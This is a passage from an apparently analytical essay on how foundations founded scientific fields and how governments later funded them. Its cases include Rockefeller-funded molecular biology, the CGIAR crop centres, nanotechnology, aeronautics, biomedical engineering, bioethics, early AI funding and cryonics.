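Kay also had to show that the officers' aims affected what scientists did. Sinsheimer, who had known Beadle, Pauling and Delbrück, found the idea that anyone had manipulated them "close to ludicrous". Kay (1993) replied that she had never claimed this. She argued that the Foundation had stated its aims openly, and that the scientists "used" the Foundation as much as it used them, often telling the officers how to plan. In her account, patrons and researchers "coproduced" molecular biology, sharing a general outlook without agreeing on everything.

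This claim is more believable but harder to test, because if both sides already wanted roughly the same thing, we can't easily tell what the Foundation's social aims added. Kay conceded in the book that no written record shows Pauling acting on those aims in the 1930s. She pointed instead to a 1958 broadcast in which he talked of purifying "the pool of human germ plasm". Sinsheimer thought Pauling meant sparing families the tragedy of seriously ill children. Either way, what Pauling said in 1958 is poor evidence of why he took up proteins more than twenty years earlier.

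The grants look rather ordinary. In 1933 the Foundation gave Caltech $50,000 for biology under the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, with $30,000 for research in 1934 and the rest for staff over the next two years. Morgan's group wanted to find out how the genes in a fertilised egg produce the finished features of the animal, and some of its members measured how embryos changed shape at a marine station. Eugenicists, doctors and cattle breeders might all hope to use the results one day.

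Kay thought the emphasis on molecules drew money and attention away from questions such as how cells specialise and how species form, which then stayed unsolved for decades. Sinsheimer answered that biologists were now making rapid progress on these questions with the methods of molecular biology. Both could be right, since research on a question can stall for thirty years until the right tool exists and then advance quickly. But Morgan's grant was for one of the questions Kay considered neglected, so the Foundation did not exclude that question at the start.

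In a second letter, Sinsheimer wrote that science follows the structure of nature, and that molecular biology arrived when X-ray diffraction, isotopes, electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges made it possible. But the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for some of those instruments. Sinsheimer also admitted that the high cost of some experiments now limited what scientists could do. Ultracentrifuges were already expensive in the 1930s, and whoever paid for them had some say in who got one.

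The dispute spread to *Science*, where the historian Robert Olby reviewed Kay's book and placed Caltech's rise in the context of the West Coast's industrialisation and eugenics movement. Two Caltech biologists replied in *Biology at Caltech* (Sinsheimer and Horowitz, 1993). Much of this argument was about the character of individual scientists, which can't settle whether biology would have developed differently under another funder.

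Britain provides a better test. The Medical Research Council funded protein crystallography for different reasons than the Rockefeller Foundation did, yet its Cambridge laboratory produced much the same molecular biology as Caltech. The two cases are not fully independent, because the Foundation had supported Perutz earlier. Still, while Kay seems right about why the Rockefeller trustees liked this biology, the field probably would have flourished under funders with other motives.

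The Foundation probably had more influence on how biologists worked. In a later book, which García Deister cites, Kohler argues that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. Governments could hire those people and use their methods without hearing about the "science of man".

### Perkins and Cullather on the Cold War

John Perkins made a similar argument about crop research in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997), a history of wheat breeding in the United States, Mexico, India and Britain. He found that American planners had come to believe that population growth would exhaust resources and cause hunger, that hungry people would turn to communism, and that communist revolutions would endanger the United States. Important evidence came from a 1951 paper by the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural advisers, who warned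 that communism made attractive promises to underfed people and that democracy would have to deliver more. Perkins inferred that high-yielding wheat was partly an instrument of national security.

Nick Cullather, in *The Hungry World* (2010), focused more on how the planners defined the problem. Once American officials had described Asian poverty as too few calories for too many people, better seed looked like the obvious remedy and land ownership looked secondary. Cullather also argues that President Johnson's government played up the Indian famine of 1966–67 for political reasons, while Johnson released grain in small shipments to make India invest more in farming. On this view, the Green Revolution's reputation for averting mass starvation comes partly from its promoters.

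Defenders of the programme rightly point out that the work in Mexico began during the Second World War, so the Cold War can't explain why it started. The Cold War explanation fits the later expansion into Asia much better, and Perkins relies on it mainly there.

They can also point out that an official who wanted funds in the 1950s had good reason to mention anti-communism, whether the project was a dam, a language course or a rice institute. This makes the 1951 paper ambiguous, but less so than a speech to Congress would be, because the advisers were writing for their own foundation, which didn't need to persuade voters.

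Indian leaders had a strategy too. Perkins himself stresses that they wanted to grow their own wheat so that India would depend less on foreign suppliers. The same seed could serve both American officials who feared revolution and Indian officials who wanted independence from the United States.

Cold War strategy probably had more influence on the choice of places and crops than on the biology, since the dwarfing genes would have worked equally well whatever the funders' motives. The strategy helps explain why so much effort went into wheat and rice for Asia, and why increasing the harvest came before land reform.

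It is harder to tell whether governments inherited this agenda, because they already shared it. USAID officials had worried about hunger and communism for years, independently of the Rockefeller Foundation, before the agency began funding the centres in 1969. A historian could show that a founder's purposes passed to its successor only if the successor had not already held them. The donors of the 1970s already held these purposes, though within twenty years many of them had different aims.

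### Officers and panels

A simpler effect of the change of payer was that the directors of the federal agencies had less discretion over grants than Weaver, as Kohler noted. The size of the agencies would have reduced the directors' discretion even without peer review. Weaver's office had 39 biology projects to follow in 1934, at an average of $6,700 a year. Prices had doubled by 1955, when the NIH awarded $40.4 million, enough for about 3,000 projects at Weaver's average after adjusting for inflation. Weaver and three colleagues needed three years to make 531 laboratory visits, so an NIH director who wanted to know every grantee would have needed many more people doing the same work. Somebody else had to judge the proposals, and other scientists were the obvious people to ask.

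Unlike an officer, a panel has to agree on what to fund. Suppose two of ten reviewers think a physicist's plan to study proteins is brilliant and the other eight think it is a waste of money. The plan gets a poor average score, but an officer who agrees with the two can fund it anyway. He can also be badly wrong, as Weaver had been about quantum mechanics, and nobody in the field can overrule him. Peer review prevents some of the officer's best and worst decisions, but it protects against favouritism, which matters more when the money comes from taxpayers.

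Public money does not always bring this change. Harold Himsworth, secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council, personally backed Perutz. The council was much smaller than the NIH and gave its secretary more freedom. A foundation worried about losing this kind of judgement in a handoff should therefore consider the agency's size and rules as well as who funds it.

### More centres and more aims

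In the CGIAR, the new funders changed what was researched. Robert Chandler, the first head of the rice institute in the Philippines, reportedly said the aim was to "double the pile of rice". McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform*, counts about 20 food commodities added since then, as well as forestry, fisheries, water management, policy and the training of national research services. By 1998, according to the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003), the mission was to promote food security and eradicate poverty through research, partnerships, training and policy support, with sound management of natural resources.

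The CGIAR took on all this work gradually. Wilfried Thalwitz, a former chairman, told the World Bank's evaluators that it was one of the few successes of international cooperation, so donors "tended to pile on it new tasks and new expectations". Each addition was close enough to the existing work to seem reasonable. Breeding rice led to questions about irrigating it, then about the river that supplied the water, and then about the forest upstream.

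| | 1971–80 | 1981–90 | 1991–2000 | 2001–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres at the end of the period | 13 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Given by the ten largest donors | $435m | $1,424m | $2,110m | $2,960m |
| Share of that from the United States and the World Bank | 44% | 48% | 39% | 37% |
| Share of that from foundations | 10% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The shares come from the donor lists in Özgediz's CGIAR history. No foundation was among the ten largest donors in the 1980s or 1990s, and the 7 per cent in the last column is the share of the Gates Foundation, which began giving in 2004. Five centres joined CGIAR between 1991 and 1993, four of which already existed. Two mergers and one closure then reduced the total from 18 to 15.

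The terms of the funding changed even more than the donors did. Core funding fell from about 70 per cent of the total in the early years to about 30 per cent in the 2000s. Suppose a centre has $10 million a year. With $7 million of core funding, its director can pay for the buildings, the seed bank and the administration, and still put $1 million a year into a breeding project that will take fifteen years. With $3 million, the fixed costs may use up nearly all of it. The director then has to ask donors to fund the breeding project three years at a time, with separate results to report for each grant.

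McCalla, an economist who had chaired the CGIAR's technical committee, argues that research organisations can't work well without a stable core. Scientists need a lasting professional home and working laboratories, and project grants alone don't keep the doors open. He gives the World Bank and USAID credit for providing long-term core funding in the early years, at times as much as 35 per cent of all costs. This let aid agencies pay for research while keeping their officials from choosing the topics or hiring the scientists. (McCalla wrote the paper as a consultant to the Gates Foundation, which decided not to publish it but let him do so.)

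The table suggests that a change in who paid explains only part of the fall in core funding. The combined share of the United States and the World Bank fell by 11 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2000s, while core funding fell by about 40 points over the whole period. Existing donors must also have begun to tie more of their money to projects.

As donors attached instructions to most of their money, the technical committee lost the influence that core funding and the World Bank's role as donor of last resort had given it. Centres had more reason to please the donors who wrote the instructions. They also faced more reviews. Each CGIAR review of a centre took five to seven experts and cost $200,000 to $300,000, and donors to particular projects usually wanted separate evaluations as well.

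Some of the later widening of the research continued the founders' own plan, so it is too simple to say that governments spoiled the foundations' programme. McCalla says the founders had always wanted both to raise yields of the main grains and to understand the complicated small farms of the tropics, and that they built the centres in Nigeria and Colombia for the second purpose. The world had also changed, and a research system that ignored soil, water and forests in 1995 would have been hard to defend.

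McCalla's main complaint is that so little changed. The centres' mandates mostly dated from the 1960s to the 1980s and no longer fitted the new priorities, but the centres fought hard to survive, and the donors and the World Bank were unwilling to confront them. The CGIAR added programmes, committees and finally another board on top of the centres instead of closing or merging many of them. The centres' independence had made it easy for governments to join them, but it also made them hard to reform, so the institutions the foundations had started outlasted much of their original agenda.

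### Nanotechnology and the use of a name

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative shows how a government can fund work under a field's name without funding the field's original programme. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, popularised the word "nanotechnology" with *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build products piece by piece by positioning reactive molecules precisely. His *Nanosystems* (1992) gave a technical account. Drexler had admirers and a small institute but no backer comparable to the Rockefeller Foundation, so this was not a full handoff from philanthropy to government.

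President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and asked Congress for about $500 million for its first year, fiscal 2001, nearly twice what the government was already spending on nanotechnology research. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, gave the existing programme a firmer basis, though some accounts date the initiative from that law. Most of the money went to chemistry, materials science, electronics and instruments for work at very small scales. The initiative largely left out assemblers, and Drexler complained that its backers had changed the meaning of "nanotechnology".

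Many chemists thought there were good scientific reasons for leaving assemblers out. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering hollow carbon molecules, set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around it, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them, and the fingers would be too fat to fit because they would also be made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom the assembler was carrying might bond to one of them and not come off.

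Drexler replied that his designs did not use fingers of this kind. He pointed out that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines, so nothing in physics forbids the general idea. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that the cell's machines work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler's example shows that some molecular machines can build things, but not that the dry, general-purpose factories he had in mind would work.

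The 2003 Act called for a study of a related question, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee judged that no one could yet reliably predict what reactions, speeds and error rates such systems might achieve, and it recommended experiments to test the theory. This assessment was more favourable to Drexler than Smalley's had been, but it also meant that after twenty years his programme still lacked the demonstrations that might have persuaded a review panel.

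Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests that Drexler's supporters may have hurt their own field by seeking popular attention before doing much technical work, and by disparaging chemists in neighboring fields. (He sees the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.) When the government began funding the field, those chemists were well placed to advise on how to spend the money and had little reason to help Drexler's supporters.

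They could also fairly call their own research nanotechnology. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used "nano-technology" in 1974 for very precise machining, and the microscopes that let scientists see and move single atoms did not come from Drexler's programme. So the initiative did not simply take his field from him, but its budget isn't evidence that the government had accepted his ideas.

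### More money, the same questions or better answers

A founder who cares about particular research has to check whether the new funder still pays for it, because a field's total funding can grow without supporting that research. Total funding is the easiest measure of a successful handoff, and all these fields did well by it. But by the same measure, the nanotechnology initiative would count as a success for assemblers, which it was not.

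Whether a field keeps the same questions can't be the whole test either, because its founder may have asked the wrong ones. Suppose a foundation pays plant breeders to look for wheat that resists a certain fungus. A ministry takes over the funding, finds that changing the planting date controls the fungus more cheaply, and closes the breeding programme. Farmers are better off even though the foundation's research has ended.

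Better answers matter most, but they are the hardest to measure because nobody sees what the abandoned research would have found. It is easier to check why a new funder dropped a question. Before leaving, the founding philanthropy could write down which results would justify giving up each line of work. Ten years later, an outsider could check whether the new funder had obtained such results or had merely lost interest.

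The Medical Research Council would easily pass this test, because it paid Perutz and Kendrew to work on the structure of proteins until they found it. The nanotechnology initiative is a more doubtful case, because its managers had serious objections to assemblers but no decisive experiment. The CGIAR's donors kept funding plant breeding, but they spread the centres' attention over many other subjects, even though breeding, according to the World Bank, had made the CGIAR's reputation.

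## Five other fields compared

Molecular biology and crop research both ended up with large public budgets, but two cases can easily share a feature by coincidence. Philanthropists also paid for early work in aeronautical engineering, biomedical engineering, bioethics and artificial intelligence (AI), and governments began funding each of these in a different way. They never funded cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. If a condition was present in those four fields but not in cryonics, the founder of a new field has some reason to try to create it.

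### Aeronautical engineering

American civil aviation was dangerous in the early 1920s, and the US government was doing much less to promote it than European governments were. The US Air Mail Service had one death for every 273,000 miles it flew in 1921 (Schwartz 2021, *The New Frontier of Aviation*). Only five American universities taught aeronautics in 1922, and only Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave degrees in it.

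Daniel Guggenheim, who had made his fortune in mining, gave New York University $500,000 for a school of aeronautics in 1925. His son Harry, a wartime naval pilot, had shown him the university's appeal. In January 1926 Daniel told Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, that he was setting up a fund for aviation, which he endowed with $2.5 million. According to JTA's *$2,500,000 Fund for Promotion of Aeronautics Established by Daniel Guggenheim*, he expected it to bridge a gap of perhaps ten years, until aviation could go ahead on its own. The fund closed in 1930, after less than five. (JTA's *Guggenheim Aviation Fund Ends Work* puts its spending at nearly $5 million, which is hard to square with the endowment even after a final gift of $500,000.)

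The Guggenheim fund gave universities more than $2.6 million (Eberhardt and Komerath, *The Guggenheim Schools of Aeronautics*, 2009). After New York, the largest grants were $305,000 to Caltech, $300,000 to Georgia Tech and $290,000 to the University of Washington. Most of the money was for buildings and wind tunnels, much like the capital grants of the Rockefeller boards. Washington got its building only because the state agreed to equip it. Caltech used its new laboratory to attract Theodore von Kármán, a leading aerodynamicist, from Germany. The fund also worked on safety, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Enabling Aeronautics and Commercial Aviation* credits the fund's $150,000 in prizes with the first flight by instruments alone, in 1929.

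Harry Guggenheim came back from a tour of Europe convinced that commercial aviation could not progress until the government took responsibility for it. On 20 May 1926, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which put Hoover's Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and running airways. The Guggenheim fund was then four months old and had hardly begun its work, so its results can't have persuaded Congress.

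The government also funded aviation research before the Guggenheims did. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal body, had given Stanford $4,000 for a wind tunnel to test propellers. William Durand, who ran that research, had chaired the NACA and was a trustee of the Guggenheim fund when it gave Stanford $195,000.

The large public sums came with the Second World War. Caltech's rocket experiments of 1936 led to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose engineers developed rockets to help military aircraft take off. After the war MIT was the largest defence contractor outside industry. The armed forces would have paid for aeronautics in wartime even without the Guggenheims, but thanks to the fund they could hire more engineers and use laboratories that already existed. Six of the seven Guggenheim schools were still running in 2009 and generally ranked among the best in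 the country.

### Biomedical engineering

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who built a large electrical connector company, believed engineers could do much more for medicine. He died in 1975, and he and his wife left $131 million to a foundation. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006), the NIH and the National Science Foundation were then turning down requests to fund bioengineering research, and few universities considered it a proper field.

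Whitaker had suggested that the foundation spend everything within 40 years of his death. Its governing committee took up his suggestion in 1990 and decided to spend much faster than the usual 5 per cent of assets a year. During the stock boom of the 1990s, the foundation gave away as much as $60 million a year. Peter Katona, its last president, said the foundation could fund nearly every highly rated proposal. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed Into Existence* puts the Whitakers' total spending on the field at more than $700 million.

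The foundation's money helped start 30 university departments. In its last 15 years it also gave $275 million to researchers under 30. It asked universities to match its grants, or come close, so that they would have their own commitment to maintain. In the mid-1990s its officers began talking to other funders about taking over, and they announced the closure years before the foundation shut in June 2006. Some researchers worried that it had trained more bioengineers than there were jobs for.

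By then the field had its own part of the NIH, the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering. Shu Chien, who led the engineers' side of the campaign for it, describes the history in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering* (Chien, 2004). In 1967 the NIH asked for a study of how to use engineering, and the study committee considered an institute but did not recommend one. Radiologists organised in the mid-1970s, and the engineers formed a federation of scientific societies in 1991 with strong support from the Whitaker Foundation. Bills for an imaging institute failed in 1996 and 1997. The NIH preferred a small coordinating office with about $2 million a year and no power to make grants.

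In 1999 the two groups joined forces. One group's member societies had more than 45,000 radiologists and imaging scientists, and the other's had more than 35,000 engineers, scientists and clinicians. Many of them lobbied Congress. The Senate passed the bill on the last evening of its session in December 2000, and President Clinton signed it two days before it would have lapsed.

The NIH was already spending heavily on the field before the new institute was created. Physics Today's *New NIH Institute Seeks to Serve Physicists and Engineers in Medicine* (2001) puts its grants for imaging and bioengineering at more than $1 billion in fiscal 1999, about 17 times what Whitaker gave in its best years. Much of the new institute's budget came from this existing NIH funding. Its 2002 budget of $111.7 million included $67 million from other NIH institutes, and a further transfer of $150 million accounts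 for most of the rise to $278.2 million in 2003.

The engineers lacked money for work that was not tied to one organ or disease. Ferenc Jolesz, who ran imaging research at a Harvard hospital, told Physics Today that applicants had to "fake it" and name a specific disorder. Review panels also wanted a hypothesis to test, which did not suit someone trying to build a better detector. In 1999 and 2000 the NIH took steps to make its reviews more open to this kind of work, and its application form came to allow a new design or technology as an aim. For many engineers, this change may have mattered as much as the institute.

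Chien told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that bioengineering would have developed without Whitaker but would have taken 20 more years. He is well placed to judge but not neutral, since he worked at a university institute that bears Whitaker's name. A long delay is believable for the departments but harder to believe for NIH spending on imaging, because hospitals wanted better scanners and Congress was doubling the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 anyway.

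### Bioethics

Theologians and philosophers developed bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, because most American doctors did not want to spend their time on those questions. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that doctors had not faced before, and scandals over research on patients made the questions urgent.

Muehlhauser studied bioethics more closely than any other case in his survey. He estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation and John D. Rockefeller III helped fund the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969 and soon published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation funded an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate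 students.

The federal government supported bioethics from the beginning, since the National Endowment for the Humanities was also an early funder of the Hastings Center. But it contributed more by giving bioethicists authority. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to bioethicists, who had already studied the questions. Scholars hired early by the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report, the federal statement of principles for research on human subjects, and the textbook that many medical schools adopted. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

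Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, explains this success by comparing countries. European doctors faced the same new treatments, but their professional societies kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903, so American officials had to look elsewhere for advice.

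If Baker is right, the foundations' timing mattered more than their method. They paid for full-time scholars a few years before officials sought experts, and the same money would probably have bought much less influence in the Netherlands. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, but he is not sure. He learned little about whether the funders had a strategy, and there is no sign that they planned an exit.

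### Artificial intelligence

Warren Weaver also had a small part in the start of AI. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked him to fund a summer workshop on machines that could think. Weaver was sceptical and left the decision to Robert Morison, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's biological and medical research. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy wanted $13,500 for two months and Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, calling it "a modest gamble" on a subject that was still hard to grasp.

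Philanthropy Roundtable credits this grant with having "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge". McCarthy was more modest in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), recalling that the money arrived too late for most people's summer plans and doubting that they had spent all of it. He wrote that some of those invited never came, that most of the others stayed briefly and at different times, and that "there was no real joint work".

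Only two groups brought results from working programs. Arthur Samuel had taught a computer at IBM to improve at checkers. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the US Air Force had paid for almost all of that work. So IBM and the Air Force had already funded the field's best work when the Foundation made its grant.

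The workshop gave the field its name, which McCarthy had chosen for the proposal. He believed the name helped two years later, when he and Marvin Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner of MIT for a laboratory and Wiesner was enthusiastic. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine from an existing laboratory that depended on military money.

The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing. One ARPA project at MIT had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent about a third of it on AI. That share, roughly $770,000 a year, was about 100 times the Dartmouth grant. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, believed that AI would help officers command forces and control weapons, but he left researchers largely free to choose their problems.

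ARPA also made little use of peer review. *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, describes how it funded well-connected groups without formal competition. Licklider had taught at MIT, gave it a great deal of public money, and later returned to run the project he had funded. He had as much freedom as Weaver and a much larger budget. The arrangement worked well for computing, but it left AI dependent on a few officials. In 1973 Congress restricted the agency to funding work with a direct military use, and the leading laboratories had to justify their grants on that basis.

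Philanthropists returned to AI in the 2010s, and this time companies overtook them as funders. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years as a charity. In 1956 nobody could sell a thinking machine, so researchers who needed large computers had to turn to the military for funding. By 2019 investors expected to profit from AI, and OpenAI set up a company to raise money from them.

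### Cryonics

Cryonics began in the 1960s, when donors and enthusiasts started funding companies that store bodies at very low temperatures. By about 2015 these companies had preserved some 250 people. No government has taken over the funding, and most scientists think it very doubtful that preserved people could ever be revived.

Muehlhauser suspects that cryonicists, like Drexler's supporters, hurt their own field by antagonising scientists in a neighbouring one. Those scientists were cryobiologists, who study how living tissue survives cold. According to a history by a cryonicist, which cryobiologists would surely dispute, the cryobiologists fought back by calling cryonicists frauds until threatened with a lawsuit, changing the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatening to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

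The quarrel with cryobiologists can't explain much by itself, since bioethicists also annoyed the established profession, and they won. But doctors had neglected medical ethics, whereas a public agency would naturally ask cryobiologists about freezing. They would have said, correctly, that nobody could revive a frozen person, and that was probably reason enough to refuse funding.

### What the five cases have in common

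| Field | First private money | What it bought | What brought governments in | Planned exit | Public money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautical engineering | Guggenheim family, $3.5 million to $5 million, 1925–30 | Seven university schools, wind tunnels, safety prizes | War | Yes, in about ten years | Military research contracts |
| Biomedical engineering | Whitaker Foundation, over $700 million, mid-1970s to 2006 | Departments, buildings, grants to young researchers | Medical demand, then a lobbying campaign | Yes, within 40 years | Over $1 billion a year from the NIH by 1999 |
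| Bioethics | Rockefeller, Kennedy and others, $10 million to $20 million, late 1960s to 1970s | Two research institutes, courses, textbooks | Scandals and court cases | None known | Commissions and legal rules more than large budgets |
| Artificial intelligence | Rockefeller Foundation, $7,500, 1956 | A workshop and a name | The Cold War | A single grant | About $770,000 a year at MIT alone in the 1960s |
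| Cryonics | Individual donors, total unknown, since the 1960s | Storage companies and publicity | Nothing | No | None |

The most consistent condition was existing public funding, which a founder can't take credit for. In all four fields that governments took up, a public body was paying for related work before the foundation had finished, and usually before it had done much. The NACA was funding propeller research and the Air Force was funding Newell and Simon. The NIH spent far more on imaging and bioengineering than Whitaker did, and a federal agency helped to open the Hastings Center. USAID was also paying the crop centres before the CGIAR existed. Strictly speaking, none of the four is a case of a foundation paying first and a government taking over. The foundations went first only in parts of these fields, such as university departments of bioengineering.

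Those public bodies also had their own problems to solve. The armed forces needed aircraft and computers, and officials needed advice on what doctors should be allowed to do to patients, but no agency needed frozen bodies. This fits the view that governments fund fields for their own reasons, which also explained the biology budgets after 1945. Biomedical engineering is a partial exception, because engineers and radiologists lobbied for their institute and won it over the NIH's objections. But they mostly changed who controlled money that the government was already spending.

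Trained people and an institution that could employ them mattered in three of the four fields. The armed forces could give contracts to the Guggenheim schools, and a federal commission could hire from the Kennedy Institute. These institutions did not need the CGIAR's elaborate terms for sharing costs, because the government bought research or advice from them. AI is the exception, because the Dartmouth workshop trained hardly anyone and ARPA built the main university centres itself.

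Larger gifts did not consistently bring government money sooner. Whitaker spent more than 90,000 times the amount of the Dartmouth grant, yet its field got an institute only after about 25 years, while ARPA's money came six years after the Dartmouth workshop. Later public funding is also a poor measure of a grant's value. By that measure, the $7,500 Dartmouth grant would rank among the best in history, but McCarthy's own account undercuts that ranking.

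Planning an exit did not bring governments in either. The Guggenheims and Whitaker both announced that they would leave and then did, but the closing of the Guggenheim fund was not what brought the army to aeronautics. Planning helped in a smaller, more practical way, because Whitaker's matching rule and the Guggenheims' bargain with Washington state gave recipients something of their own to protect after the donor left.

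### How often the usual methods work

Muehlhauser carried out his survey for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know how to support the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. His main finding was that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

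He also found that fields differ greatly in how much they owe to such efforts. American geriatrics, the medicine of old age, owes them a great deal. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants to the field, worth $451 million, and he has little doubt that it would have grown much more slowly without them. Environmentalism owes very little to such efforts. Between 1965 and 1970 the share of Americans who wanted the government to do more about pollution rose from 17 to 53 per cent in one poll. Local organisers put on about 12,000 events for the first Earth Day in 1970, and major donors seem to have helped with very few of them.

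Supporters of free-market economics had a strategy and good luck. They spent decades building up scholars and research institutes, and were ready when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited their rivals. Some of them were also rich and stood to gain from the policies. Muehlhauser warns that the same strategy may not work for ideas that don't benefit rich people.

The word "often" needs some care because of how he found his cases. He started with lists of philanthropic successes, including one from a book on American foundations and one from Philanthropy Roundtable's almanac, and added suggestions from colleagues and fields he already knew. From these he picked cases that resembled AI risk research as it stood in 2016 and that had good written histories. A field that died after ten years of foundation support would rarely appear on such a list, and few people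 would have written its history. He can therefore show that the usual methods were present in many successes, but not how frequently they fail.

He says he looked at bioethics fairly thoroughly, though he read or skimmed only a few of the main histories. His studies of the other fields were quicker and, in his words, "more impressionistic". He allowed himself less than ten hours for the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book that he admired. His survey is a good source of hypotheses, and he does not claim much more for it.

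### Who writes the histories

Many of the people who describe these fields have ties to the funders. The almanac of Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, calls the school of aeronautics at New York University the nation's first, although Michigan had taught the subject since 1914. The Rockefeller Archive Center keeps the Rockefeller Foundation's papers. A grant from the Lilly Endowment, a large foundation, paid for the reporting in the 2025 article on philanthropy and AI. These ties don't make their facts wrong, and the Archive Center prints Morison's doubts about AI in full. But a historian who works from a foundation's files will tend to see the foundation as central to events.

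Histories written from the government's side have the opposite slant. In a book about the value of public support for computing, the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, gives ARPA most of the credit for AI. The book drew partly on interviews with people who had run the leading AI centres and had good reason to be grateful to ARPA. Historians of AI can at least compare the two sides' accounts, and McCarthy, who took money from both, had little reason to flatter either. Biomedical engineering has no such check, because most of the testimony about what Whitaker did comes from its own officers and grantees.

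Five cases are also too few to separate one cause from another. In aeronautics, war, rising budgets and trained engineers all arrived within about fifteen years, and comparing it with bioethics cannot show which was necessary. Cryonics is the only failure among the five, but it is hard to learn from because it differs from the other four in nearly every way. It had no large foundation and few scientists, and what it claimed might be impossible.

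### The failures that would help

A more useful failure to study would be a field that governments ignored despite sound science, able researchers and ten years of generous foundation money. If such fields had fellowships, centres and journals as often as the successful ones did, a founder couldn't use those things to predict whether public money would follow. Fields that governments built without a foundation's help would be just as informative, since they would show how much a founder adds.

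The best comparisons would involve one donor and several fields, and the Guggenheims are a small example. One of their fund's last acts was to create an airship institute, in the same years and with the same kind of grant as the schools of aeronautics. The US Navy's airships *Akron* and *Macon* crashed in 1933 and 1935, the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and large airships never attracted as much public money as aeroplanes. The donor used the same method for both, so the difference must lie in the technology and in what the armed forces wanted.

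Funders can study their own failures when they want to. In the 1970s conservative donors spent millions on law firms meant to win cases of public importance, but the firms won few. A 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation described this failure bluntly, and by the 1990s many donors had moved their money to new organisations that did better. Muehlhauser counts this among the clearest examples of funders learning from a mistake. Such examples are unusual because most foundations have no reason to publish a list of the fields that failed.

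A historian could list every subject that a foundation named as a priority in a given year and follow each one for thirty years. Weaver's 1932 plan would be a good place to start, because it included the earth sciences, which the trustees soon dropped. The Navy and other agencies still paid for a great deal of geophysics and oceanography after the war. This suggests that a field could lose its place in Weaver's programme and still get government funding, though it is not a clean test, because Rockefeller money had helped to found the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in 1930.

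## What the crop research returned, and whether public money lasted

The value of crop research is easier to estimate than that of molecular biology or bioethics, because economists can measure harvests and date the release of new crop varieties. Several economists have estimated the total value, but none tried to estimate what the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations added. That amount is much smaller, since governments paid for most of the research after 1971, but it can be roughly calculated from the economists' figures.

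### What the international centres added

In *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, Evenson and Gollin (2001) traced the origins of more than 8,000 modern varieties of 11 food crops released between 1965 and 1998. The international centres had made the original cross for 36 per cent of them. National programmes had bred another 22 per cent that had an ancestor from a centre. The centres made this large contribution while employing about 3 per cent of the developing world's maize researchers and 4 per cent of its wheat researchers.

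Evenson and Gollin then used a computer model of world food markets, in which yields, farmland, trade and prices affect one another, to estimate how 1999 would have looked in two scenarios. In the first, farmers in developing countries had no new varieties after 1965. Food crops would have cost 35 to 66 per cent more, and 32 million to 42 million more small children would have been malnourished. In the second, there were no international centres, but national programmes made up for some of the loss by producing 25 to 50 per cent more varieties than they actually did. The economists concluded that 50 to 60 per cent of the Green Revolution might have happened without the centres, which leaves 40 to 50 per cent attributable to the centres.

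This result depends heavily on how national programmes would have responded without the centres, which Evenson and Gollin had to assume. They also found that breeding material from the centres had raised national investment in breeding by 15 per cent. Without that material, national programmes might have done less rather than more. But donors could have given those programmes the money that went to the centres. The centres' true share could easily lie outside 40 to 50 per cent.

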